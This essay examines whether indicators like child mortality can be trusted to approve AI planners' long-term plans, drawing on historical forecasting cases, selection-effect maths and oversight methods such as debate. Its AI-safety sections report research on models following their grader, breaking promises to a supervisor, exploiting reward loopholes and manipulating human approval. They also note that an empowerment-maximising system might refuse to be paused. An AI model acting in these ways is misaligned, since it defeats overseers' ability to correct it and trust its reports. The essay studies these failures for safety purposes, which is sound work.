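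But the rise in infant deaths may not have happened. In 1986 the demographers Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver argued in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* that the evidence for it was weak, because officials had been trying to register deaths more completely. If 60 of every 1,000 infants in a region die and officials record a third of the deaths, the reported rate is 20. If officials start recording half, the reported rate rises 50 percent, to 30, although no more infants are dying. The CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* raises the same problem and mentions evidence that earlier infant mortality was much higher than reported.

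Anderson and Silver (1997), in *Issues of Data Quality in Assessing Mortality Trends and Levels*, conclude that infant mortality in parts of the southern Soviet Union was in some cases three or four times the official figure. They also point out that recorded infant deaths were lowest in December and highest in January, an obvious sign of faulty records. Some people let their opinion of the country decide which indicators to trust. Anderson and Silver criticise them for thinking all Soviet statistics were fake but believing the official numbers whenever these showed something bad.

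Deaths among adults are better evidence. By 1975, death rates had risen by almost 20 percent for people in their fifties and more than 30 percent for those in their forties. Anderson and Silver think the reported increases in Russia and Latvia are credible. *Man-made Disaster* describes infant mortality in the last Soviet years as fairly low, while life expectancy at age 15 kept falling further behind western Europe's because of heart disease, violence and alcohol. Todd was probably right that Soviet society was in trouble, even if his most famous evidence was partly an illusion.

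It is less clear that Todd could tell from these figures that the state would fall. He allowed "ten, twenty or thirty years" for it, in a passage quoted in Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society*, so any collapse between 1986 and 2006 would have counted. Health in the former Soviet Union got even worse after 1990, but the Russian state survived. The experts Todd contradicted were looking at economic output and military strength, according to Reaction. People measure those too, so Todd's advantage was in judging which numbers to look at, not simply in using numbers instead of intuition.

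### Tunisia and Egypt before 2011

The Arab uprisings seem to support the opposite conclusion. In November 2010 the United Nations Development Programme listed Tunisia among the ten countries whose health, education and income had improved most since 1970. The next month a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire to protest his treatment by officials, and by mid-January the president had fled. Egypt's president resigned four weeks later, although the country's economy had also been growing and its child mortality had fallen by well over half in twenty years.

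Ordinary people in Tunisia and Egypt had been rating their lives less highly. The polling company Gallup asks people to rate their present life and the life they expect in five years, each from 0 to 10, and classes those who give high ratings to both as "thriving". In Tunisia, the share who were thriving fell from 24 percent in 2008 to 14 percent in 2010. In Egypt, it fell from 29 percent in 2005 to just over 10 percent in 2010. GDP per person rose in both countries over the same years.

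Both sets of figures were right. More children were surviving, and people were less satisfied. The mistake was to use health and income as a proxy for how people felt about their lives, or for how secure their rulers were. A government that looked only at the UN's index would have missed the anger, but so would an economist in Paris with no data. It took a survey to show how widespread the discontent was. That survey is itself an indicator, because Gallup asks the same question every year, so people's judgments can be counted and tracked over time.

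Some of the conventional statistics also looked bad. About three in ten young Tunisians who wanted work couldn't find it. Egypt's official poverty rate had risen from about 17 percent in 2000 to about 22 percent in 2009. Someone who looked at a broader set of indicators would have had more reason to worry, though probably not enough to predict a revolution.

Gallup's figures didn't predict a revolution either. The company published the comparison in February 2011, after Tunisia's president had gone and while crowds were filling the centre of Cairo. Falling satisfaction often doesn't lead to revolution. According to the World Happiness Report, India had one of the world's largest declines in how people rated their lives between the late 2000s and the late 2010s, but it had no revolution.

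### Why famous cases prove little

People remember the Soviet and Arab cases because their outcomes were so surprising. Dawes saw the same selective memory in clinicians who defended their intuition with stories about a patient the formula had got wrong. He suggested that they write down every prediction in advance so that they couldn't forget the failures. Todd went on to forecast the decline of the United States and, in 2024, the defeat of the West, and one correct forecast of decline proves less when the forecaster has made several.

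A fair test would include every country where an indicator pointed to trouble, even those where no crisis followed. Jack Goldstone and colleagues came close to this in 2010 with a statistical model of civil wars and other political crises since 1955. The model used only four factors, including infant mortality, and distinguished countries that would have a crisis two years later from stable ones with more than 80 percent accuracy. This is good evidence for infant mortality as a warning sign, although the model used a country's rate relative to other countries, while Todd relied on a rise in the rate.

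Even so, a government that acted on each warning would usually be acting on a false alarm. Suppose 2 countries in 100 are heading for a crisis, and the model correctly classifies 80 percent of those countries and 80 percent of the stable ones. On average, it will flag 1.6 of the 2 heading for a crisis and 19.6 of the 98 stable ones, so more than nine in ten of its warnings will be wrong. A later history that covered only the countries that had crises could make the indicator look more reliable than it was.

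## What changes when indicators are used to choose a plan instead of describing the past?

An indicator in a plan is a forecast, so anyone who relies on it has to trust whoever made it. Other statisticians can check UNICEF's figure of 37.4 child deaths per 1,000 births in 2024 against their own data. If an AI system proposes a fifty-year plan and predicts a rate of 2, there are no deaths to count yet. The prediction comes from a model of how the world would respond to the plan, and people much less capable than the planner may be unable to check that model.

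People could test a planner on its predictions about the near future, but two forecasts can agree closely at first and still end up far apart. For example, child mortality might fall by 4 percent a year in one forecast and by 1.6 percent in the other.

| Years from now | Falling 4% a year | Falling 1.6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9 | 36.8 |
| 5 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

After one year the gap is less than one death per 1,000 births, and a routine revision of the survey data could hide it. After fifty years, one figure is more than three times the other.

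People also never find out what would have happened under the plans they rejected, or without the plan they chose. If child deaths fall, the plan may have caused the drop, or deaths may have been falling anyway.

Measured figures can also be biased, as the Soviet Union's infant mortality figures were. But those figures covered deaths that had already happened, so demographers could later find signs that the records were incomplete. A wrong forecast for 2076 may leave no such signs for decades. A forecaster that also wrote the plan is especially hard to trust. If developers trained the planner to produce plans that people approve, overly optimistic forecasts would have helped it succeed whenever nobody could detect the error.

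### Why the winning plan disappoints

Even an unbiased forecaster will usually overestimate the plan that scores highest. This selection effect occurs because being good and being overrated both raise a plan's score, so the highest-scoring plan is usually both good and overrated.

Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each plan's forecast score is its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the middle, so

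expected best score = 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6

True values and errors vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score:

expected true value of the winner = 4.6 / 2 = 2.3

The forecasts are right on average across all 1,000 plans, but the forecast for the chosen plan is 2.3 points too high. Searching through more plans leads to a better choice, but also to a larger gap between its forecast and its actual result.

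| Plans compared | Expected best score | Expected true value of that plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Choosing the plan with the highest score is still sensible here, since a plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average. But the score can mislead people when they compare that plan with a policy whose value they know more accurately. If present policy has a true value of 3, a plan that scores 4.6 looks like an improvement but will, on average, make things worse. Anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can correct for this by halving the scores, but nobody knows this for plans unlike anything people have tried.

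Halving also fails when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose 500 of the plans make modest changes, with errors as before, while the other 500 rebuild society and have errors three times as large. The highest-scoring modest plan will score about 4.3 and be worth about 2.1, while the highest-scoring radical plan will score about 9.6 but be worth only about 1. The plan with the highest score overall would therefore nearly always be a radical one, because the effects of radical plans are harder to predict.

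Using more forecasters can help if their errors are independent. Averaging the scores of four such forecasters raises the value of the winner of the original 1,000 plans from 2.3 to about 2.9. But averaging doesn't help if all four learned from the same data and make the same mistakes. This matters for arrangements like Drexler's, in which AI systems check each other's plans.

All these figures assume that enormous errors almost never happen. Like the sizes of wars, however, forecasting errors may be heavy-tailed. A model that leaves out a new disease or a limit on the water supply could be wrong by far more than usual. Suppose errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The chance that an error exceeds a large number *x* is then about 0.21/*x*³. Among a million plans, the largest error will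 typically be around 60, while even the best plan has a true value of about 5. The plan with the largest error gets the highest score, but its expected true value is about 0.06, hardly better than a random choice, so past a certain point searching through more plans makes the result worse.

True values could also be heavy-tailed, since a few plans might be extraordinarily good. If they had the same distribution as the errors, a huge score would be about equally likely to come from an extraordinarily good plan or from a large error.

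### Improving the number alone

The selection effect would occur even if the planner didn't exploit its indicators. A capable planner could also break the link between an indicator and what people take it to represent. Child deaths have been a good sign of wider development because they fell as food, clinics and schooling improved, and nobody had a cheap way to make them very rare without most of those improvements. Vaccines have already weakened this link somewhat, and a planner that searched for the cheapest way to reduce child deaths might weaken it much further.

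A plan can improve an indicator without falsifying data or improving the conditions the indicator is meant to track. For example, a country might have two regions, each with a million births a year. If child mortality is 20 per 1,000 in the rich region and 80 in the poor one, the national rate is 50. If a plan then pressures families in the poor region to have half as many children, the country would have 60,000 child deaths among 1.5 million births, a rate of 40. National child mortality would fall by a fifth, but no child would be safer because the rate in each region would be unchanged.

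In Hanoi in 1902, the government tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for their tails, but people cut off tails without killing the rats, according to von Gaudecker and Stenhammar's *Proxy failure*. Before the payments began, tails would have been good evidence of dead rats. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

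The philosopher Sven Neth examines when pursuing a proxy does harm. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which every good thing uses up limited resources and the proxy covers only some of the good things. Whoever maximises the proxy will eventually push everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on those things could go to the proxy instead. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and their resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20:

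best combination: *x* = *y* = 3.32, total value 6.64

most happiness possible: *x* = 4.25, *y* = 0, total value 4.25

Maximising happiness alone hurts a society that starts with 3 of each (a total of 6) but slightly benefits one that starts with 2 of each (a total of 4). Harm is certain in the long run only if the proxy omits something so important that losing all of it would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever else they gained. A single-minded campaign to save children's lives might therefore benefit a country where a third of children die, but a country where nearly all children already survive has more to lose.

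The model doesn't show how soon the damage would come. It also assumes that people can trade any good thing for any other. For most of history, they couldn't give up food to improve child survival, because children need food to survive. The result therefore applies to child mortality only to the extent that a planner finds ways to keep children alive without the other things their survival used to require.

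### Getting what we can measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how this could happen to a whole society. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is harder to use for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to serve goals that are easy to measure much better than goals that are not. A police force judged on complaints and on how safe people feel could hide its failures and suppress complaints.

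At first, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. As the world grew more complicated, they would have to leave this work to AI systems too, and those systems would also pursue something measurable. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while, and average incomes would not show the problem during that time.

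*Critiquing “What failure looks like”* (2019) offers a reassuring precedent in which intuition caught what a formula had missed. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever the computer chose. It chose 500 gallons of vinegar. After he took vinegar off the list, it chose 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he dropped the formula and settled on a common-sense diet. Dantzig could recognise these errors because he knew what a normal meal was. Someone who can't picture the outcome of a plan might not recognise a similar error.

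The economist Robin Hanson raises a more general objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He points out that economists have long studied agents, people paid to act for others, and have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest losses. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with more capable advisers.

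This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone is the problem. But Hanson also says agents are harder to manage when they know or do things that neither their employer nor rival agents can see, when results are noisy, and when they can easily coordinate with each other. Much of this fits an AI planner, since the results of a fifty-year plan are extremely noisy and many copies of one AI system might coordinate better than human advisers do.

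People could still stop once they saw things getting worse, as Dantzig did. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, explains why they might not manage to. A country or company that gave up its AI systems could fall behind competitors that kept them. Businesses that profited from the systems would lobby against restrictions. With most indicators rising, people could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Eventually society might be unable to function without the systems, or the systems might resist being changed. Clarke compares this to the British colonisation of New Zealand, where each Māori chief needed guns and at first gained from trade, while the Māori as a whole lost control of their future. Christiano similarly argues in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that once AI systems do most of the work, people have no other way to get it done.

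In a comment on Clarke's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah questions one of its examples, a biased algorithm that helps police predict crime. Shah isn't sure that people would, on reflection, prefer biased human officers to the algorithm if it reduced crime and saved money. Human institutions pursue crude targets too, so it isn't enough to show that an AI system's target is imperfect.

### Institutions that no longer need people

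Indicators could also lose their meaning even if no AI system exploited them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems took over more of these roles, institutions would lose less by neglecting people.

National income has been a fair sign of how people live partly because producing more required healthy and educated workers. Any indicator that relies on this link can become less reliable when human work accounts for a smaller share of output. Suppose better clinics would make people 10 percent more productive. If human work accounts for 60 of every 100 units of output, the clinics add 6 units, but if it accounts for only 2, they add 0.2. Output could then keep growing without the clinics, and the economic case for them has almost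 disappeared even though the moral case is as strong as ever.

Institutions sometimes look after people they don't need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Norway has large oil revenues and still treats its citizens well, though it was a democracy before it found the oil. But both groups can vote, so these examples mainly show that people do well when they have some other form of power. We don't know whether votes would still give people power in an economy that hardly needed them, because no such economy has existed.

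### Do AI systems pursue the score itself?

How far an AI planner would exploit its indicators depends on what its training taught it to aim for. Developers train many AI models by trial and error, with an automatic grader scoring each attempt. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend will behave the same as one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

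*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI model does what it believes its grader rewards or what it believes its developer wants. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training and gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the copies broke the promise.

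| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator and, less consistently, in trivial choices such as which quotation marks to use in a program. In those choices, later versions more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law, while their preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

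The 87 percent should be interpreted carefully, because the late version had broken the promise about as often before the researchers gave it any new beliefs. Learning that the grader valued honesty did change its behaviour. The study also covers only one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the model had not had the safety training that models normally get before release. Nobody has shown that a model would treat a plan for a country the same way.

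*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. One possible explanation is that Olmo's training was less varied. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, a general habit of pursuing the score becomes more likely as training tasks become more diverse, because a habit that works on every task beats a separate trick for each one. Nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

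Broader evidence suggests that models learn to exploit flawed scoring. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models in four games with built-in loopholes and found that they often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. Learning to use a particular loophole seems to be related to pursuing the score in general, although the two are different. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. When choosing a programming style, one model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

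Some researchers expect language models to avoid such behaviour because the models learn from human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that they absorb human values along with knowledge and have no drives of their own that would lead them to mislead people. But a model can learn what people value without acting on it. In an example published by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leaders regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the program, and broke its promise.

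This also makes good test results harder to interpret. The rate at which AI models visibly misbehave is an indicator, and it has been falling. Apollo Research asks whether the models are behaving better or only getting better at doing what they predict their graders will reward.

### Would human approval work any better?

None of these problems is specific to indicators. If people instead chose whichever of the 1,000 plans impressed them most, they would also tend to pick one they had overrated, because impressions contain errors too. If the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the winner's expected true value is 3.24 times the correlation between the scores and the true values. That correlation is 0.71 in the original example, which gives 2.3. The Illinois students' predictions had a correlation of only 0.33 with actual grades, compared with 0.60 for the formula with equal weights.

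students' judgment: 3.24 × 0.33 ≈ 1.1

formula: 3.24 × 0.60 ≈ 1.9

These numbers show that replacing a flawed indicator with a less reliable impression makes the selection effect worse. They don't measure how well people would choose between plans, because judging a civilization is very different from predicting grades.

A planner could also learn to win approval without deserving it. Several of Christiano's examples describe this, such as persuading people instead of helping them find out what is true, or raising the satisfaction they report instead of improving their lives. He also imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into believing their money is changing the world. A system that had learned to follow its grader would presumably follow human judges just as closely if it were graded on their approval.

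One of the remedies Neth considers is to pursue a proxy only as long as people have an overall sense that things are getting better. This needs no exact measure of value, and it would have led Dantzig to reject the vinegar diet his program recommended. But the same difficulty arises if the easiest way for the planner to keep pursuing the proxy is to influence that sense.

Intuition is better evidence about a plan when it played no part in selecting that plan. If people feel uneasy about a plan, and nobody has used such reactions to train the planner or rank its proposals, the planner has had no chance to learn how to avoid provoking them. An indicator that the planner has never encountered has the same advantage.

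## If nobody can follow an AI's plan, are indicators the least bad basis for approving it?

Suppose a devout villager from the Europe of 1500 could see how people live there today, and had to say whether the world should go that way. Much of it would horrify them, including the half-empty churches, the unmarried couples living together, and the many old people living alone. It would be hard to explain a pension fund or a software company to them. But the villager, who had probably buried some of their own children, would understand at once that nearly all children now survive.

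People judging an AI's plan would be in a similar position. They couldn't follow how it would produce its outcome, and what they could picture of that outcome might repel them. Most people alive today would say that a villager who accepted the modern world because more children survive in it had judged better than one who rejected it out of revulsion. The best argument for indicators is that people can still recognise and count a few good things, such as children surviving, even when everything around them has changed.

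Our agreement proves less than it seems to, because we grew up in the world the villager is judging. Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) discusses a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. She knows that if she has the child, she will love it and be glad she had it. But if she waits, she will be glad of that too. The same reasoning supports both choices, so it can't show which is right. The problem remains even when Harman sets aside cases where the later gladness is unreasonable or comes from misleading evidence. If Europe had stayed devout and kept its large families, its people would probably approve of that world as well.

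A planner might therefore correctly predict that the people living under its plan will be glad of it. That would be weak evidence for the plan even if nobody had manipulated them, because people living under a rival plan might be just as glad.

The case for child survival is stronger because it doesn't depend on our approval. Parents in 1500 wanted their children to live, and so do parents now. An indicator that people accept before and after a great change is more trustworthy than one that only the later generation values, such as the freedom to divorce. But we chose the indicator in this story. The villager might have preferred to count how many people die with the last rites, and by that measure the modern world is a disaster. If the villager believed that unbelievers go to hell, no number of surviving children would make up for the loss of faith. The story shows that people can understand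 an indicator even when they can't understand the way of life that produced it, but not that the indicator should outweigh everything else.

### What a readable number can hide

The villager can at least look around, but someone judging a plan might have only its forecasts for child deaths, poverty and war. Very different worlds would fit the same figures. In one, people govern themselves and live as they like. In another, an AI system assigns everyone a home, a job and companions, and prevents any meeting that might lead to a fight.

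Readable numbers could also make people too confident. Anyone who reads that 2 children in 1,000 will die probably pictures a country like Norway, because such countries have rates that low today. But the forecast doesn't show that the future society would resemble Norway in other ways.

Adding a satisfaction survey to the list wouldn't solve the problem. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI systems can shape what people want while giving it to them. If they do, the fact that people get what they want is weaker evidence that they are living well.

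The alternatives to indicators have weaknesses too.

| Basis for approval | Can people check it afterwards? | Can the planner manipulate it? | What does it miss? | Does it work if nobody understands the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators alone | Yes, but perhaps decades too late | Yes, by improving only the number | Whatever nobody counts | Partly, since the numbers stay readable |
| Intuition about a described outcome | Hardly, because people's standards may change too | Easily, by choosing the description | Whatever the description omits, and how likely the outcome is | No |
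| AI explanation and debate | Only on questions of fact | Yes, if false arguments can persuade | Flaws that no critic finds | Partly, if people can follow the arguments |
| Small reversible steps | Yes, after each step | Less easily | Harm that appears late or all at once | Yes, if harm shows before it is permanent |
| Refusal | No, because nobody sees what the plan would have done | Not to get a plan through, if people refuse everything | The benefits of the rejected plans | Yes |

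Intuition about a described outcome does worst, because the judges depend on whoever writes the description. The villager could be told that in the future nearly every child survives, hardly anyone starves and priests preach freely, or that the churches are empty and old people die among strangers. Both descriptions would be fair, but the villager would probably give opposite verdicts on them.

### Can other AI systems explain the plan?

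One way to reduce this dependence is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on facts about little-known technologies, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds over which of two statements was true, and the share of people who chose the true one rose from 41.3 percent before the debates to 57.6 percent afterwards. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had made sure about half the participants held a mistaken general belief about the topic. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the two statements, and their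 accuracy did not improve.

Debate helped, but people who had heard both sides were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Groups did better. When the researchers combined several people's answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9, though the second change was not quite statistically significant.

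An earlier experiment shows the danger of hearing only one side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while a single adviser left it at about 60. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent still had the right answer at the end. People who rely on a planner's own account of its plan would face the same risk.

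AI assistance seems to help most when people can check it against something. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers examined cases in which a court could rule against someone for not answering a debt lawsuit. With an assistant that cited documents they could open and check, the reviewers made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance owed and 48 percent fewer about the debtor's address.

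The form of the help also matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two kinds of help for people who had to say which law a piece of online content broke. One was a conventional AI explanation, and the other was "evaluative" help, meant to let people weigh the possible answers themselves. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the right law were about eleven times higher with evaluative help. If 30 percent of people would choose correctly with a conventional explanation, about 82 percent would with evaluative help. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 28.

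Somebody already knew the answers to all these questions. A debate about life in 2076 would have no known answer to check against, and part of the disagreement would be about whether that life was good. The experiments are a reason to want critics who are independent of the planner, but they don't show that people could follow those critics on a plan this large.

### Rejecting plans that nobody has explained

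In Drexler's open agency model, some AI systems propose plans and others criticise them. Drexler remarks in a footnote that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". This rule puts the burden of explanation on the planner, and people can apply it even when they cannot follow the plan.

The value lost by approving only plans with a decent explanation depends on which plans are left. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans with imperfect scores, the best-scoring plan was worth 2.3 on average. Suppose only 100 of them come with a decent explanation and are otherwise typical. The best-scoring plan among those 100 would be worth about 1.8, so the rule would keep most of the value. The loss would be far larger if the best plans were also the hardest to explain, which is quite possible when the planner is much more capable than the judges.

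If no plan qualifies, people are left with the world as it is, where 4.9 million children under five died in 2024. Suppose they reject a plan that would have cut these deaths by 4 percent a year, and deaths keep falling by 1.6 percent a year instead. Over ten years, about 5.5 million more children would die, and nobody would connect their deaths to the rejected plan.

If people reject whatever they find poorly explained, a planner that learns from their decisions will get better at producing explanations they like, and these need not be accurate.

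### One step at a time

Another option is to approve only the next part of a plan, measure what happens, and then decide again. Drexler recommends this in a follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, which also makes it clearer that people decide. *Role Architectures* calls choice "a human function", with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain. People carry out plans in steps and can revise them, so little depends on any one proposal, explanation or action. The systems then need to do only roughly what people want most of the time, because others can catch the occasional serious mistake.

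*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental support for this. People answered questions about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others.

| | Followed the assistant that had been right | Followed the assistant that had been wrong |
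|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People quickly learned to tell a good adviser from a bad one when they got feedback, but couldn't without it, even after several conversations. Jones and colleagues also found that people tended to trust the assistant from the start and lost that trust only when they saw it fail. Approving a fifty-year plan all at once would give people no chance to see the AI fail until it was too late.

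But the questions in the experiment had immediate answers, whereas a society's response to a plan may take years to show. At the two rates of decline just compared, it would take about five years for child deaths to differ by more than 10 percent, and errors in the data could hide a smaller gap. It is useful to measure indicators every year, but deciding each year whether to continue the plan might mean relying on little more than noise.

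Some actions, such as releasing a self-spreading organism, can't be tried on a small scale and then reversed. A series of reversible steps can also add up to something irreversible, for example if people gradually lose the skills they would need to manage without the AI system. And a planner that had learned to satisfy its graders might make the early stages go well because people watch those most closely. Small steps limit the damage from a bad plan only if people keep the ability to stop, so it is worth measuring whether they still can.

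### Flourishing and power as criteria for AI

In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) want to judge AI by much broader indicators than deaths and income. They propose six dimensions of a good life: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would measure each by combining surveys with other records. Relational well-being, for example, would cover both how lonely people feel and how often they volunteer. They also define a "return on flourishing" as the improvement in flourishing divided by the resources it took.

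Their most useful idea is a rule that prevents gains in one dimension from cancelling losses in another. An AI project should normally go ahead only if

- its overall effect is positive, compared with what would have happened without it;
- no important dimension falls below a level that people agreed on in advance;
- no group suffers an unacceptable loss;
- the result holds up under other reasonable weights and measures;
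- no feasible alternative is better.

In their invented example, a company introduces AI in stages over twelve months, which changes about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers lose autonomy, security and a sense of purpose. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under the rule, the company has to redesign the project before extending it.

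Ruan and colleagues concede that nobody has calibrated their weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and that it isn't ready to serve as a reward for an AI system to pursue on its own. Some of their indicators are also ambiguous. More sick leave might mean that people are less healthy or that they find it easier to take time off. Ruan and colleagues recommend making flourishing the main thing that advanced AI systems maximise, yet elsewhere warn against letting the maximisation of a single score override people's rights. The warning is more convincing, because a bad measure of flourishing would fail when maximised, just as other indicators do.

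A different approach avoids defining a good life at all. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggest that AI systems should preserve and increase people's power to attain whatever goals they might have. They measure one person's power in bits:

power = log₂ (sum over all possible goals of *C*²)

Here *C* is roughly the chance that the person could attain a goal if they pursued it, reduced if doing so would take a long time. The exponent is adjustable, and they favour 2. Someone who could certainly attain any one of eight goals would have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If each attempt had only an even chance of success, the sum would be 8 × 0.5² = 2, and the person would have 1 bit.

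This would be fairer to the villager than counting surviving children. It matters only whether someone who wanted a devout life among a large family could have one, not whether people in the future go to church. The judges of a plan wouldn't have to know what people will want in fifty years.

The measure also gives extra weight to people with little power, and a parameter, ξ, controls how much. With ξ = 3, if eight people have one bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other seven can make up for the loss. Gains to eight others could, and the number needed roughly doubles each time ξ rises by one. To protect a single person against gains to everyone else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33. So although the formula is designed to protect the weakest, sacrificing someone will still raise the score if enough others benefit, unless people choose an extreme setting.

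Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other problems with their system. It might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate. It would usually prevent people from destroying it, and might sometimes refuse to be paused, because people who rely on it would lose power without it. They expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, so they suggest maximising it only "softly", meaning that the system doesn't always take the highest-scoring action. They call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

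It also matters whose power a system counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase one user's influence over a small grid world shared with a bystander. They measured power differently, by how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated worlds, although nobody had told the assistant to do harm. A plan could similarly empower the people who approve it at the expense of those who had no say.

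### Two plans

Two hypothetical plans show how much the basis for approval matters. Plan A would rebuild a country's institutions all at once, and nobody could follow the plan or undo it. Plan B would change one region at a time, with yearly measurements and a new decision before each stage.

| | Today | Plan A in 50 years | Plan B in 50 years | Minimum condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 37 | 2 | 5 | At most 10 |
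| People in extreme poverty | 10% | 0% | 1% | At most 3% |
| People with someone to turn to in trouble | 80% | 72% | 80% | At least 75% |

An index that averages the percentage improvements favours plan A:

plan A: (94.6 + 100 − 10) / 3 = 61.5

plan B: (86.5 + 90 + 0) / 3 = 58.8

Someone who relied on a description might choose either plan, depending on who wrote it. Debaters could attack the model behind plan A's forecasts, but if the judges couldn't follow the argument, their decision would be little better than a guess. Debaters could also argue about plan B's next stage, and its results would help show who was right. The rule against unexplained plans excludes plan A and allows plan B only if the planner can explain the next stage. Anyone who insists on reversible steps must choose plan B.

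Minimum conditions also lead to plan B, but for a different reason. Plan A would leave too many people with nobody to turn to, and lower child mortality can't compensate for that. Cutting child deaths from 5 to 2 per 1,000 doesn't help a plan qualify, because both figures are already below the limit of 10, so the planner has no reason to sacrifice other things for it.

The difference is large in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, where maximising happiness alone left a total value of 4.25 out of a possible 6.64. If people instead require a happiness of at least 3, the remaining resources can produce up to 3.58 of beauty:

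2³ + 2^3.58 ≈ 20, for a total value of 6.58

But the requirement only leaves room for beauty, without making anyone provide it. A planner that pursued some third goal might stop at exactly 3 and use up everything else. Similarly, a rule that nobody may live on less than $3 a day would permit a world where most people live on $3.01. Minimum conditions can rule out some terrible outcomes, but people still need another way to choose among the plans that pass.

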